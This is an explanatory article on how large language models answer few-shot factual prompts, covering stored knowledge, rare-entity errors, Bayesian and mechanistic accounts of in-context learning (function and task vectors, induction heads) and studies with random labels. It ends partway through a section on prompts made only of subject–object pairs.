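# Few-shot factual answers from large language models and why they fail on rare entities

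## What is a few-shot factual prompt?

A few-shot factual prompt is a short text that shows a language model several solved examples of a factual relation and then a new case to complete. The simplest ones are lists of pairs. Given "France Paris, Spain Madrid, Germany", a language model will usually continue with "Berlin", although the word "capital" does not appear in the prompt. If the last country is instead Palau, a Pacific island state of fewer than 20,000 people, the correct continuation is "Ngerulmud". A weaker model may well produce "Koror", the country's largest town and its capital until 2006. A reader who did not already know the capital would have no reason to doubt this false answer.

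### The model and its training text

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point it computes how likely every token in its vocabulary is to come next, given the tokens so far. The probability of a whole text of N tokens is the product of these single steps:

p(w₁, …, w_N) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(w_N | w₁, …, w_N₋₁)

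To produce text, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the end and repeats the calculation. In the list above, "Berlin" is the most likely continuation after "Germany". The calculation doesn't check whether the continuation is true. Some token is always the most likely, after "Palau" as well as after "Germany", and the program writes "I don't know" only if those words are a likely continuation, which they seldom are after a list of countries and cities.

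These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, a large set of numbers. Training adjusts them bit by bit so that the model gives a higher probability to the tokens that come next in the training text. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, introduced GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters that trained on 300 billion tokens, mostly from web pages. The prompt is the text a user gives the trained model, and it does not change the parameters. So if a prompt contains no information about Palau, anything the model writes about Palau has to come from the parameters. Researchers call this the model's stored (or parametric) knowledge, and they call answering without documents, search or other tools closed-book answering.

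A model's stored knowledge depends on its training text. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) compares models trained on ordinary text with models trained on anonymized text. On LAMA, a fill-in-the-blank test of facts described below, a three-billion-parameter model scored 40.3% when trained on ordinary text and 3.8% when trained on anonymized text.

### Two jobs in one prompt

Databases of facts usually store a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, for example (Germany, capital, Berlin). In these terms the opening prompt consists of two subject–object pairs and a third subject, with the relation left out. To complete it correctly a model has to do two things: infer the relation from the pairs, and find the object that stands in that relation to the new subject. If s is the new subject, o a possible object and r a possible relation, the split looks like this:

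P(o | examples, s) = Σᵣ P(r | examples) × P(o | s, r)

A neural network need not keep these two factors apart, but separating them shows where an error can come from. Paris, Madrid and Berlin are each both the capital and the largest city of their country, so the prompt fits two relations equally well and the German case can't distinguish them. Palau can, because its largest city, Koror, is not its capital. A model that outputs "Koror" may have inferred "largest city" and found the right object, or it may have inferred "capital" and had no better answer stored. Adding "Australia Canberra" to the examples would rule out the largest-city reading, so if the model still output "Koror", the error would be in finding the object.

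The wording of a few-shot prompt can state the relation that the examples would otherwise have to convey. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of the internal parts of language models, uses prompts that begin "The capital city of Peru is Lima" and continue with similar sentences for Seoul and Riyadh. Because each sentence names the relation, the examples mostly show what form the answer should take.

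In 2019, inferring a relation from example pairs still required a special procedure. *Inducing Relational Knowledge from BERT* (2019) starts with example pairs and looks for a sentence pattern that expresses what they have in common. "Rome is the capital of Italy" gives a usable pattern, while "The Eiffel tower is in Paris, France" gives one that becomes nonsense when Rome and Italy fill the gaps. The method then fine-tunes BERT, a Google language model, to judge whether a new pair belongs to the relation. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on one task, which changes its parameters. A few-shot prompt requires none of these steps, and this was a large part of what surprised people about GPT-3.

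### Why most entities are rare

How hard it is to find the object depends on how much of the model's training text is about the subject, and some subjects are mentioned far more often than others. Under a rule of thumb called Zipf's law, the entity with the nth most mentions gets about 1/n as many as the entity with the most. If a text mentions 10,000 people, places and things a million times in all, the top entity gets about 102,000 mentions, the hundredth about 1,000, and the last about 10. The top 100 entities get 53% of all mentions, and the bottom 5,000 get 7%.

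Real text looks much like this. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, counted how often 215 countries and territories occur in the training text of OLMo-2, a family of models whose training data is public. China appears 441 million times, France 211.5 million, Brazil 67.3 million and Luxembourg 6.8 million. Even Luxembourg is much better known than most named things. *KALA* (2022) found some 60,000 entities in the training portion of a news question set. More than 20,000 of them occur exactly once, while the broadcaster CNN occurs about 20,000 times. According to *Entities as Experts* (2020), the one million most frequent entities in English Wikipedia account for 86% of its linked mentions. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, traced about 400 million mentions in English Wikipedia, including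 pronouns and phrases like "the team", to more than seven million entities. The average is under 60 mentions per entity, and because the distribution is so skewed, the typical entity must fall well below that.

How often a fact comes up in training also depends on its source. GPT-3's training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but covered only 44% of its largest source, a filtered crawl of the web. A fact with one sentence in Wikipedia therefore came up three or four times, while a fact with one sentence on an obscure web page probably never came up.

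A rare entity, also called a "long-tail entity", is a person, place or thing that seldom appears in the training text. Most developers do not publish their training text, so researchers use popularity as a stand-in for how often people write about an entity. One measure of popularity is the number of statements about the entity in Wikidata, the free database that accompanies Wikipedia. *TailNLG* (2026), for example, takes 20,000 entities of one kind, such as artists, finds the top fifth that holds 80% of all the statements, and classes the rest as long-tail. Another measure is the number of views of an entity's Wikipedia page, but these counts need cleaning. Pew Research Center (2026) left the article on Cleopatra out of an analysis of Wikipedia traffic because Google's voice assistant had used it as a sample query, which inflated its view count.

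Wikidata counts are not a very good stand-in for how often an entity appears in training data. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) compared them with counts in Dolma, a public training corpus, for all the entities in a large Wikidata extract, and found a correlation of only 0.29 on a logarithmic scale. Noise of that kind would tend to weaken a link between frequency and accuracy more than create one, so a fall in accuracy from popular to less popular entities probably understates the real fall with training frequency. But the popularity of any single entity is a poor guide to how often it appeared in a given model's training data.

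### Language models as stores of facts

Researchers have queried language models for facts since about 2019. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel et al., 2019) introduced LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis) to measure how many facts such models hold. LAMA turns each fact triple into a sentence with a blank, such as "Dante was born in ___", using one handwritten template per relation. The model ranks about 21,000 candidate words for the blank. Petroni and colleagues say a model knows a fact if it can predict the missing object, and their main score is the share of facts for which the right word ranks first.

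BERT-large, the best model tested, scored 32.3% on the main part of the test, which covers 34,039 Wikidata facts in 41 relations. A baseline that always gives the most common object for a relation, whatever the subject, would score 22.0%. A model could therefore get two thirds of the way to BERT-large's score without knowing anything about any particular subject. The gap between the two depends on the type of relation. Where each subject has its own object, as with capitals, the baseline scores 1.8% and BERT-large 74.5%, so guessing the most common object can't explain BERT-large's result. Where many subjects pair with many objects, as with countries and their diplomatic partners, the baseline scores 22.0% and BERT-large 24.3%.

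BERT makes mistakes like "Koror". Petroni and colleagues found that it generally predicts an object of the right type even when the object is wrong. When asked for the birthplace of Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, a composer from Florence, it ranked Rome first, Florence a close second, and Naples, Milan and Bologna behind them, so it had narrowed the answer down to little more than an Italian city.

Models also tend to favor common names when they guess. Petroni and colleagues found that BERT did better on objects that its training text mentions often, but the number of mentions of the subject made no such difference. That is odd, given how far accuracy fell for rare subjects in later measurements. Chan and colleagues observed the bias toward common names directly when they trained small models on questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Early in training, the models picked the country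 they had read about more often, in this case France, which is wrong. The bias faded with more training, but even at the end the models did better when the right answer was also the more frequent name.

LAMA is a limited measure because it accepts only single-token answers and uses one template per relation. With only one template, a model may fail to produce a fact stored in its parameters because the wording does not suit it. Petroni and colleagues therefore call their scores a lower bound, and *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) notes that more varied prompts raised BERT's results considerably.

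The term "closed-book question answering" comes from Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, who compared the model to a student who has to study everything before an exam and can't bring any materials. They fine-tuned T5, another Google model, on questions and answers without the documents that usually accompany them. Bigger versions did better. On TriviaQA, a collection of questions from quiz league websites, the score rose from 29.1% with 220 million parameters to 50.1% with 11 billion. They also reported that the model "hallucinates realistic-looking answers when it is unsure", which is the drawback that concerns us here.

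### GPT-3 with and without examples

T5 needed fine-tuning before it could answer questions. Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 without fine-tuning in three settings: zero-shot, with at most an instruction; one-shot, with one solved example; and few-shot, with as many examples as fit in the model's 2,048-token context window, typically between 10 and 100. For closed-book questions, they used 64 examples drawn at random from each dataset's training questions, each written as a question labelled "Q" and an answer labelled "A".

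They used three question sets. One TriviaQA question is which artist painted *Nude Descending a Staircase*, and many spellings of Marcel Duchamp count as correct. WebQuestions consists of web searches whose answers are in Freebase, an older database of facts. One example is what school Burne Hogarth established (the School of Visual Arts). Natural Questions also consists of web searches, with answers in Wikipedia. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, alongside the scores of two fine-tuned systems of the time. One is the largest T5 with extra training on names and dates. The other, RAG, uses retrieval, meaning it fetches documents and reads the answer from them.

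| System | Natural Questions | WebQuestions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, no examples | 14.6 | 14.4 | 64.3 |
| GPT-3, one example | 23.0 | 25.3 | 68.0 |
| GPT-3, 64 examples | 29.9 | 41.5 | 71.2 |
| T5, fine-tuned, closed-book | 36.6 | 44.7 | 60.5 |
| RAG, fine-tuned, with retrieval | 44.5 | 45.5 | 68.0 |

In 2020 the TriviaQA column stood out because a model with no training on the task had beaten a system that could look things up. Test questions might have leaked into the training text, so Brown and colleagues searched for overlaps. They examined six groups of tests more closely, but these three question sets were not among them.

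Examples added 7 points to GPT-3's score on TriviaQA and 27 on WebQuestions. Brown and colleagues suspected that the WebQuestions questions, or the style of their answers, were unlike most of GPT-3's training data, and that the examples let it adapt. This seems right, since a model can't learn which school Burne Hogarth established from 64 questions about other people, but it can learn that the expected answer is a bare name and not a sentence. The scoring was strict enough for this to matter. When Roberts and colleagues went through 150 Natural Questions answers that the automatic scoring had marked wrong for T5, they judged only 62% of them to be real errors. Another 27% were acceptable answers that were worded differently or missing from the answer key, and the rest belonged to questions that nobody could answer without more context. Some of GPT-3's gain from examples probably came from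 questions it had previously answered correctly but in the wrong form.

Even with 64 examples in the prompt, GPT-3 missed about 70% of the questions in Natural Questions. Brown and colleagues noted that these questions require very fine-grained knowledge of Wikipedia, which may have tested the limits of the model's capacity. With the same number of examples, accuracy on TriviaQA rose with model size, from 7.0% at 125 million parameters to 57.5% at 13 billion and 71.2% for the full model. Larger models also make better use of examples, so this increase doesn't reflect stored facts alone, but accuracy without any examples rose just as steeply, from 4% to 64%.

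GPT-3 is long obsolete, but this style of test is still in use. *NanoKnow* (2026) tests small models on Natural Questions with and without documents, and again finds that the larger ones answer more questions unaided. When GPT-3 was new, the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg called its ability to generalize to a task from a few examples "very very impressive" in his slides *GPT-3 as a few-shot pattern recognizer*. He then went through several cases under the heading of memorizer and interpolator, leading up to a slide that reads "Until it breaks".

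In 2020, nobody knew how a network with fixed parameters infers the relation "capital of" from two pairs of names. Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learned a new task from its examples or recognized one from its training. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) gave a partial answer. It isolated function vectors, which are internal vectors, built from the examples, that make a model carry out the task the examples show.

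## How does the model work out the relation from the examples?

Researchers have given a statistical and a mechanical explanation of how the model works out the relation. In the statistical explanation, the model behaves as if it were weighing up which relation would have produced the pairs in the prompt. The mechanical explanation traces which parts of the network carry the relation from the examples to the place where the answer appears. The two fit together fairly well, although nobody has derived one from the other.

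### Weighing the possible relations

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2021) gives the statistical account of in-context learning, the usual name for what a model does with a few-shot prompt. The explanation starts from the training text, where a document tends to stick to one kind of content. A short biography, for instance, often goes from a name to a nationality and then to an occupation. A model predicts such a document better if it first works out what kind of document it is, a hidden property that Xie and colleagues call the document's concept. Given "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", the model infers the pattern of name and nationality in the same way, and GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability after "Marie Curie was".

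For a list of pairs, the concept is the relation r. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each relation once the model has the examples:

P(r | examples) ∝ P(r) × P(o₁ | s₁, r) × … × P(oₙ | sₙ, r)

The prior P(r) is the probability of relation r before any examples, and each later factor is the probability that r yields object oᵢ for subject sᵢ.

Suppose that only "capital" and "largest city" are in play, and that lists of capitals are somewhat more common, so the priors are 0.6 and 0.4. Suppose also that each relation yields its correct object with probability 0.95, and that "largest city" yields Canberra for Australia with probability 0.01. (The largest city is Sydney.)

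| Examples so far | P(capital) | P(largest city) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| France Paris | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| France Paris, Spain Madrid | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| France Paris, Spain Madrid, Australia Canberra | 0.993 | 0.007 |

The first two pairs fit both relations and change nothing, while the third multiplies the odds in favor of "capital" by 95.

Xie and colleagues prove a general version of this. Leaving the priors aside, the weight of a wrong relation compared with the right one is exp(n × L), where L is the average over the n examples of log[P(example | wrong relation) / P(example | right relation)]. In the table the three logarithms are 0, 0 and −4.55, so L is −1.52 and the weight is about 0.01. If L stays below zero as examples are added, the weight of the wrong relation shrinks towards zero and the model's prediction becomes the best one possible. The proof needs each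 example to separate the relations by more than a certain margin, because prompts do not look like training text. For example, no biography jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", and the margin must be large enough to outweigh the error from such jumps.

The assumptions are strong. The training documents come from hidden Markov models, which are simple text generators that step from one hidden state to the next, and the model must have learned their distribution perfectly. The prompt's relation must also occur in training. Xie and colleagues built a small artificial dataset along these lines and trained networks on it. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, as the theory predicts. But bigger networks also did better than smaller ones that had fitted the training data equally well, which the theory doesn't explain. The order of the examples mattered too, although the product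 above is the same in any order, so a real model can only approximate this calculation.

According to a survey, *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), Xie and colleagues were the first to interpret in-context learning as Bayesian inference. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends this account to large models in practical use. The account doesn't explain much about how a network does the weighing. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, LSTMs, an older kind of network, learned from examples as well as transformers did, so quite different architectures can produce the same behavior.

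### Attention heads and function vectors

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer holds a vector (a long list of numbers) for each token of the prompt and updates these vectors layer by layer. If h is the vector at the last token, layer ℓ computes

h_ℓ = h_ℓ₋₁ + m_ℓ + Σⱼ a_ℓⱼ

Here m_ℓ is the output of a small network that works on each token separately, and a_ℓⱼ is the output of attention head j. An attention head copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. It computes a "query" for the current token and a "key" for each token it can draw on, and the better a key matches the query, the more weight that token gets. The head then takes a weighted sum of a third set of vectors, the "values", and adds it to the current token's vector. The model computes its prediction from the vector at the last token, and information from the examples can reach that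 vector only through attention heads.

Todd and colleagues, in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the heads that do so. They first took many prompts for one task t, such as giving the capitals of countries, and kept those that the model completed correctly. For each head they averaged its output at the last token over these N prompts, which gives the head's mean activation for the task:

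ā(t) = (1/N) × Σᵢ a(pᵢ)

Next they spoiled the prompts by shuffling the answers, as in "France Canberra, Spain Paris, Australia Madrid, Germany". On a spoiled prompt p̃ the model is much less likely to produce the right answer y. They ran it again with one head's output replaced by that head's mean activation, and measured how much of the lost probability came back. This is the head's causal indirect effect:

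CIE(a) = f(p̃ | a := ā(t))[y] − f(p̃)[y]

where f(…)[y] is the probability the model gives to y. Finally, they averaged this effect over all tasks and spoiled prompts, took the set A of heads with the largest averages, and added up the mean activations of those heads. The sum is the function vector for the task:

v(t) = Σ ā(t), over the heads in A

The set contains only 10 of the 448 attention heads in GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, and 100 of the 5,120 in Llama 2 70B, a much larger open model from Meta.

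To test the vector, Todd and colleagues gave each model a query without examples and added v(t) to the last token's vector about a third of the way through the layers. Averaged over six tasks, including country to capital, accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5% for GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% for Llama 2 70B. The test included only queries that the model had already answered correctly with ten examples, so these figures measure how much of the model's existing ability the vector can restore. They don't measure accuracy on capitals in general, or on subjects whose capital the model never learned.

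The vector also works in very different prompts. After "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J almost never gives the opposite of x, but with the antonym vector added it does so 68% of the time. The effect drops sharply if the vector is added at a late layer, which suggests that the vector triggers a computation in the layers that follow rather than already containing the answer.

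Ranking heads by how much they help misses the heads that hurt accuracy. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, examined candidate heads in three open Pythia models and found that some consistently push the model away from the right answer. Removing these "cancellers" raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six settings. A head that cancels on one task can help on another, so cancellers aren't simply defective.

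### Task vectors

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, found much the same thing at about the same time with a simpler method. They gave the model prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →" and took the whole vector at the final arrow, from a layer near the middle of the model, as the task vector. "Plum" was a dummy query, used to keep information about the real query, "Corn", out of the task vector. They then ran the model on "Corn →" alone and replaced the arrow's vector with the task vector.

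Overwriting the model's vector with the task vector at the best layer kept around 80 to 90% of the accuracy that the models reached with the examples in the prompt, across 18 tasks and seven open models with up to 30 billion parameters. Without the task vector, accuracy was only 10 to 20% of that level. Todd and colleagues had instead added the average of the whole vector at one layer of GPT-J, and reached an accuracy of only 9.5%. Much of the difference is probably due to overwriting the vector rather than adding to it, and to searching for the best layer.

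One can also translate a task vector into words by finding which tokens the model would output if the vector were at its last layer. For the country-to-capital task in LLaMA 13B, the top ten tokens included "capital", "cities" and "administrative", along with Paris, Madrid and London. The word "capital" did not appear in the prompt.

In another test, Hendel and colleagues left the examples in place and inserted the vector of a conflicting task. When the examples turned verbs into the past tense but the vector was for the "-ing" form, the model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. So the model relied mostly on the vector, even with the examples available.

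A model may not form such a compact vector. In *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch on artificial tasks and found that task vectors appeared but were often weak or spread over several places in the network.

### How several pairs become one vector

The simplest way to build the vector would be to work out a relation from each pair separately, then pool the results. Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, tested whether this is enough in Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google. They cut chosen connections between tokens by replacing the information those connections carried with information from a prompt of random words, then measured how well the model still performed. To test pooling alone, they kept only three kinds of connection: from each example country to its capital, from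 each capital to the last token, and from the new country to the last token.

With ten examples, the model got 88% of capitals right when intact and 41% with pooling alone. When Bakalova and colleagues restored the connections from each country to the next country and from each capital to the next capital, accuracy rose to 80%. So in this model, earlier pairs first influence how the network represents each later pair, and the network then pools the pairs. The first step happens mostly in the lower layers and the second in the middle and upper ones, where the heads that produce function vectors have most of their effect.

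The connections between neighboring pairs mainly carry information about type, such as which words are countries and which are cities. Replacing the countries with other countries did no harm, but replacing them with words that were not countries did. The connections from the capitals to the last token carry the relation itself. When these received information from mismatched pairs such as "France London" and "Canada Beijing", the model could no longer do the task, even though every word was still of the right type. The only exception among the five tasks was matching athletes to their sports, where the types alone were nearly enough.

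For naming capital cities, the first step matters less in bigger models. Pooling alone reached 78% accuracy in the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2, compared with 90% for the full model, and 80% in the 27-billion version, compared with 89%. But for capitalizing words, pooling alone reached only 34% even in the 27-billion version, compared with 100% for the full model.

The first step helps most when some examples are ambiguous. Verbs like "put" and "spread" are the same in the present and the past, so a pair like "put put" fits both "past tense" and "copy the word", just as Paris fits both "capital" and "largest city". When seven of the ten examples were ambiguous, the full model still gave the right past tense 95% of the time. Pooling alone was right 56% of the time, mostly because it copied the verb instead.

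Bakalova and colleagues considered two explanations. The network might use the clear pairs to interpret the ambiguous ones correctly, or it might process the clear pairs differently when ambiguous ones are present, so that the clear pairs outweigh them. To test these, they replaced the information coming from one group of examples with information from a prompt in which every example was clear. Replacing the information from the ambiguous pairs barely changed accuracy, which went from 90% to 94%. Replacing the information from the clear pairs cut accuracy to 46%, even though the replacements also came from clear examples. So the second explanation is right, at least for this model and task, and a clear pair has more effect if the network has processed it along with the ambiguous ones.

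Later work from the same group shows how the outweighing comes about. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, extracted a separate vector vᵢ for each example and found that the function vector of the whole prompt is close to a weighted sum:

v ≈ w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ

The fit accounts for at least 87.5% of the variance on average. In ordinary prompts, the heads that build the vector mostly favor recent examples. In prompts where two thirds of the examples are ambiguous, they attend more to the clear ones, and this preference grows when the examples can influence one another.

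This resembles the Bayesian calculation. Taking logarithms of Bayes' rule turns the product into a sum with one term per example. A pair that fits both relations adds the same amount to each relation's sum, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. A network that adds up vectors and gives little weight to ambiguous pairs works similarly. If it treats capitals as it treats verbs, "Australia Canberra" should dominate the vector in the example above. But nobody has shown that these vectors encode log probabilities.

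Task vectors generally improve with more examples. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, extracted task vectors from newer Gemma models after up to 32 examples. On 12 of 14 simple tasks, vectors extracted after more examples restored more of the performance. They also found that a usable vector forms only at certain tokens, chiefly the colon just before an answer. A simple classifier could also identify the task from the vectors at other tokens, but inserting those vectors into a new prompt mostly failed to make the model do the task.

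### Are these heads just copying?

An older explanation of in-context learning relies on a different kind of head, the induction head, which completes repeated sequences. If A was followed by B earlier in the text, the head attends to B when A appears again and makes B the likely next token. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that these heads play a major part in in-context learning in both small and large models, including on tasks that go beyond literal copying.

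Literal copying can't complete our opening prompt, because "Germany" has not occurred before and there is no "Berlin" to copy. Induction heads may still support the more abstract inference. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They disabled heads by fixing their outputs at an average value and measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples each.

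In the first test, disabling either induction heads or function vector heads lowered accuracy, though disabling function vector heads lowered it more. But heads that score high on one measure also tend to score fairly high on the other, so Yin and Steinhardt repeated the test without disabling the heads that ranked near the top on both. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling the remaining induction heads lowered accuracy about as little as disabling random heads, while disabling the remaining function vector heads still lowered it a lot.

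The findings conflict with the earlier work largely because the researchers measured different things. Olsson and colleagues used the difference in prediction error between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text, which shows how much a longer context of any kind improves a model's predictions. Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads affect this difference more than function vector heads do in all but the smallest models. The earlier result may therefore hold for long contexts without explaining few-shot answers.

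Induction heads and function vector heads are still related. In the Pythia models, induction heads appear after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function vector heads after about 16,000. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function vector heads start out as induction heads, and they saw no case of the reverse. They suspect that learning to copy helps the model develop the more abstract mechanism, but they did not test this by preventing induction heads from forming. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "symbolic induction heads", which continue a pattern of abstract roles instead of particular words, and finds that their output can be regarded as function vectors.

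For a list of countries and capitals, the evidence favors function vectors over induction. Bakalova and colleagues found that the attention heads that pool the examples did not give extra weight to pairs resembling the query, which an induction mechanism would do. When the task is sorting texts into categories, the model may still do something closer to copying, because a new text may closely resemble one of the examples.

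### What a single vector can't do

A task vector has to compress the information from all the examples into one vector. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* that an inserted vector acts like a single example blended from the originals. If so, it should fail on tasks that run in both directions, such as "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →", where the model has to swap the case of each letter.

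The argument uses a simplified transformer in which a task is a matrix W that turns the input x into the output y. One example can only produce a rank-one matrix, whose outputs are all multiples of the same vector. A two-way task requires both y = Wx and x = Wy, so x and y must both be multiples of that vector. This means y = cx for some number c, and applying W again gives c² = 1. The only solutions are y = x and y = −x.

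Tests on the 7-billion-parameter Llama model agreed with this. With ten examples in the prompt, the model swapped the case of letters perfectly. The task vector scored 91% for lower to upper case and 99% for upper to lower, but only 55% when the prompt mixed the two directions, which is close to guessing. The only two-way tasks on which the task vector did well were copying and antonyms, which roughly correspond to y = x and y = −x. A list that mixed "France Paris" with "Madrid Spain" would also be a two-way task.

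Li and colleagues found that the vectors also fall short on two tasks that involve counting the colors or fruits in a short list. The models improved with more examples, but the vectors recovered less than half of that performance. So task vectors and function vectors explain a good part of in-context learning, especially for simple relations like "capital of", but the model must be using something more when it succeeds on tasks where the vectors fail.

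### Examples, instructions and the answer itself

A user can also state the relation in an instruction, such as "Map a country to its capital city". Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extracted function vectors from both kinds of prompt and found mostly different heads. Of the 20 strongest heads for each kind, the two sets shared seven in Llama 3.2 3B and four in Llama 3.1 8B. This suggests that the model doesn't have a single internal "capital of" signal, which examples and instructions would be expected to produce through the same heads. Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either one alone, but in some models adding the same vector twice helped about as much, so part of the gain comes from intervening more strongly.

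Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, found much more overlap when they chose heads whose output, translated into words, describes the task. One head in Llama 3.1 8B yields "cities" both for "The capital city of Japan is" and for a list of countries and capitals, and "companies" when the task is to name a product's manufacturer. On average, examples and instructions shared 73% of these "lexical task heads". Both findings can be true because the heads that describe a task need not be the ones with the largest causal effect on the answer. Stimulating the lexical task heads restored 10% to 90% of performance, depending on the task.

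The same study distinguishes these task heads from "retrieval heads", whose output translates into the answer, such as "Tokyo". The task heads signal which of the subject's attributes the retrieval heads should fetch. Errors can arise in selecting the attribute or in retrieving it. Asked who made the Bluesmobile, the car from *The Blues Brothers*, the model sometimes names the film instead of Dodge, even though it can answer correctly with other prompts. In cases like this, the signal for the relation is too weak, and amplifying the task heads fixed some of the failed prompts.

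A model may identify the relation correctly and still give the wrong answer for a rare entity. The vector that Hendel and colleagues extracted with "Plum" as the query also worked for "Corn", so the relation does not depend much on which subject comes last, and a prompt ending in "Palau" should yield nearly the same vector as one ending in "Germany". The experiments did not test this with obscure subjects, but it follows from how the vector forms. Suppose the model gives "capital" a probability of 0.993, as in the table, but has seen little text about Palau. Under "capital", it gives Koror a probability of 0.6 and the correct answer, Ngerulmud, 0.2. Summing over both relations leaves these figures almost unchanged. Ten more pairs like "Australia Canberra" would make the model almost certain of the relation, but it would still answer "Koror".

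## Do the examples teach the model anything, or only draw out what it knows?

The Palau calculation assumes that extra examples only help a model choose the relation, so they draw out stored knowledge without adding to it. But a prompt could also contain information that is new to the model. Researchers have tested this mainly by putting wrong answers, meaningless labels or invented people in the examples and observing whether and how the model's own answer changes.

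### Recognizing a task and learning one

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, call the two possibilities task recognition and task learning. In task recognition, the model identifies a task it already knows from training and relies on what it learned there. It needs to see what the inputs x₁, …, xₙ and the outputs y₁, …, yₙ look like, but which output belongs to which input makes no difference:

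P(y | x, pairs) = P(y | x, {x₁, …, xₙ}, {y₁, …, yₙ})

In task learning, the model learns a new mapping from the example pairs, so it depends on inputs being paired with the right labels. Film reviews labeled "positive" and "negative" are easy to recognize as sentiment classification even if some labels are wrong. But if the labels are "3" and "7", the model can learn which number means a good review only from the pairs.

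Early evidence suggested that examples mostly draw out what the model already knows. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested six models, each with two scoring methods, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. With 16 examples in the prompt, replacing the correct labels with random ones usually lowered scores by no more than five points, and on average by 2.6 points for classification and 1.7 for multiple choice. Other changes generally lowered scores more. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated sentences lowered them by 3 to 16 points in most settings, and using random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label from the input. The examples therefore helped mostly by showing the possible labels, the kind of text and the layout. Min and colleagues concluded that, on a strict definition of learning,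 the models did not learn new tasks from the prompt.

Later work found that this holds best for small models and short prompts. Pan and colleagues ran 16 classification tasks on three model families with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. When the labels were random, so that models could rely only on recognition, accuracy was about the same at every model size and number of examples. Even the smallest GPT-3 was around ten points above chance with eight examples. When numbers replaced the labels, small models gained little from extra examples, but the largest improved steeply. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 matched its accuracy with ordinary labels. Pan and colleagues caution that the models might be mapping the new labels back to ideas from training, which would be a more advanced kind of recognition. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and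 colleagues, 2024) reports that the two abilities compete during training, and that more competition was associated with worse in-context learning.

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, repeated the random-label test with as many examples as fit in the prompt. They also measured the probability the model gave to the right label, which can fall well before accuracy does. Wherever a model beat chance with correct labels, random labels almost always lowered that probability. They point out that random labels do more harm with more examples and larger models, and that Min and colleagues used a fixed 16 examples and only one model above 20 billion parameters.

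The researchers also built a task whose answers no model could have learned in training: identifying which of two of them had written a private message. Llama 2 models did better than chance and improved with more examples. But the examples don't erase what a model learned in training. When the researchers swapped the labels "positive" and "negative", the models partly learned the swap but stayed less certain than with the normal labels, even with as many examples as the prompt could hold.

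More recent models can also use a made-up structure. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) places fruit names on an invented graph and tests whether a model can name the fruit two steps to the right. GPT-6.1-Terra was right more than 80% of the time after 32 examples, without writing out any reasoning.

So models do learn some things from examples. The message task has a rule to learn because a person's writing style carries over to new messages, but no rule leads from "Palau" to its capital, "Ngerulmud". Kossen and colleagues expect the labels to matter less in question answering, where examples may reveal little about the answer to a new question.

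### Prompts made only of pairs

Wu, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs*, tested prompts that list only subjects and objects, such as "Feynman 1918 Heisenberg 1901 Einstein", which the model should continue with 1879. They wanted to measure stored knowledge without depending on a prompt's wording, which can give away part of the answer. For the relation "position held", for example, the phrase "is elected" rules out professors.

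They scored the answers in two ways. In the free-text test, an answer counts as correct if the right object appears within a set number of tokens. In the multiple-choice test, the model has to assign the right object a higher probability than each of 99 other objects of the same relation, so a random guess succeeds 1% of the time.

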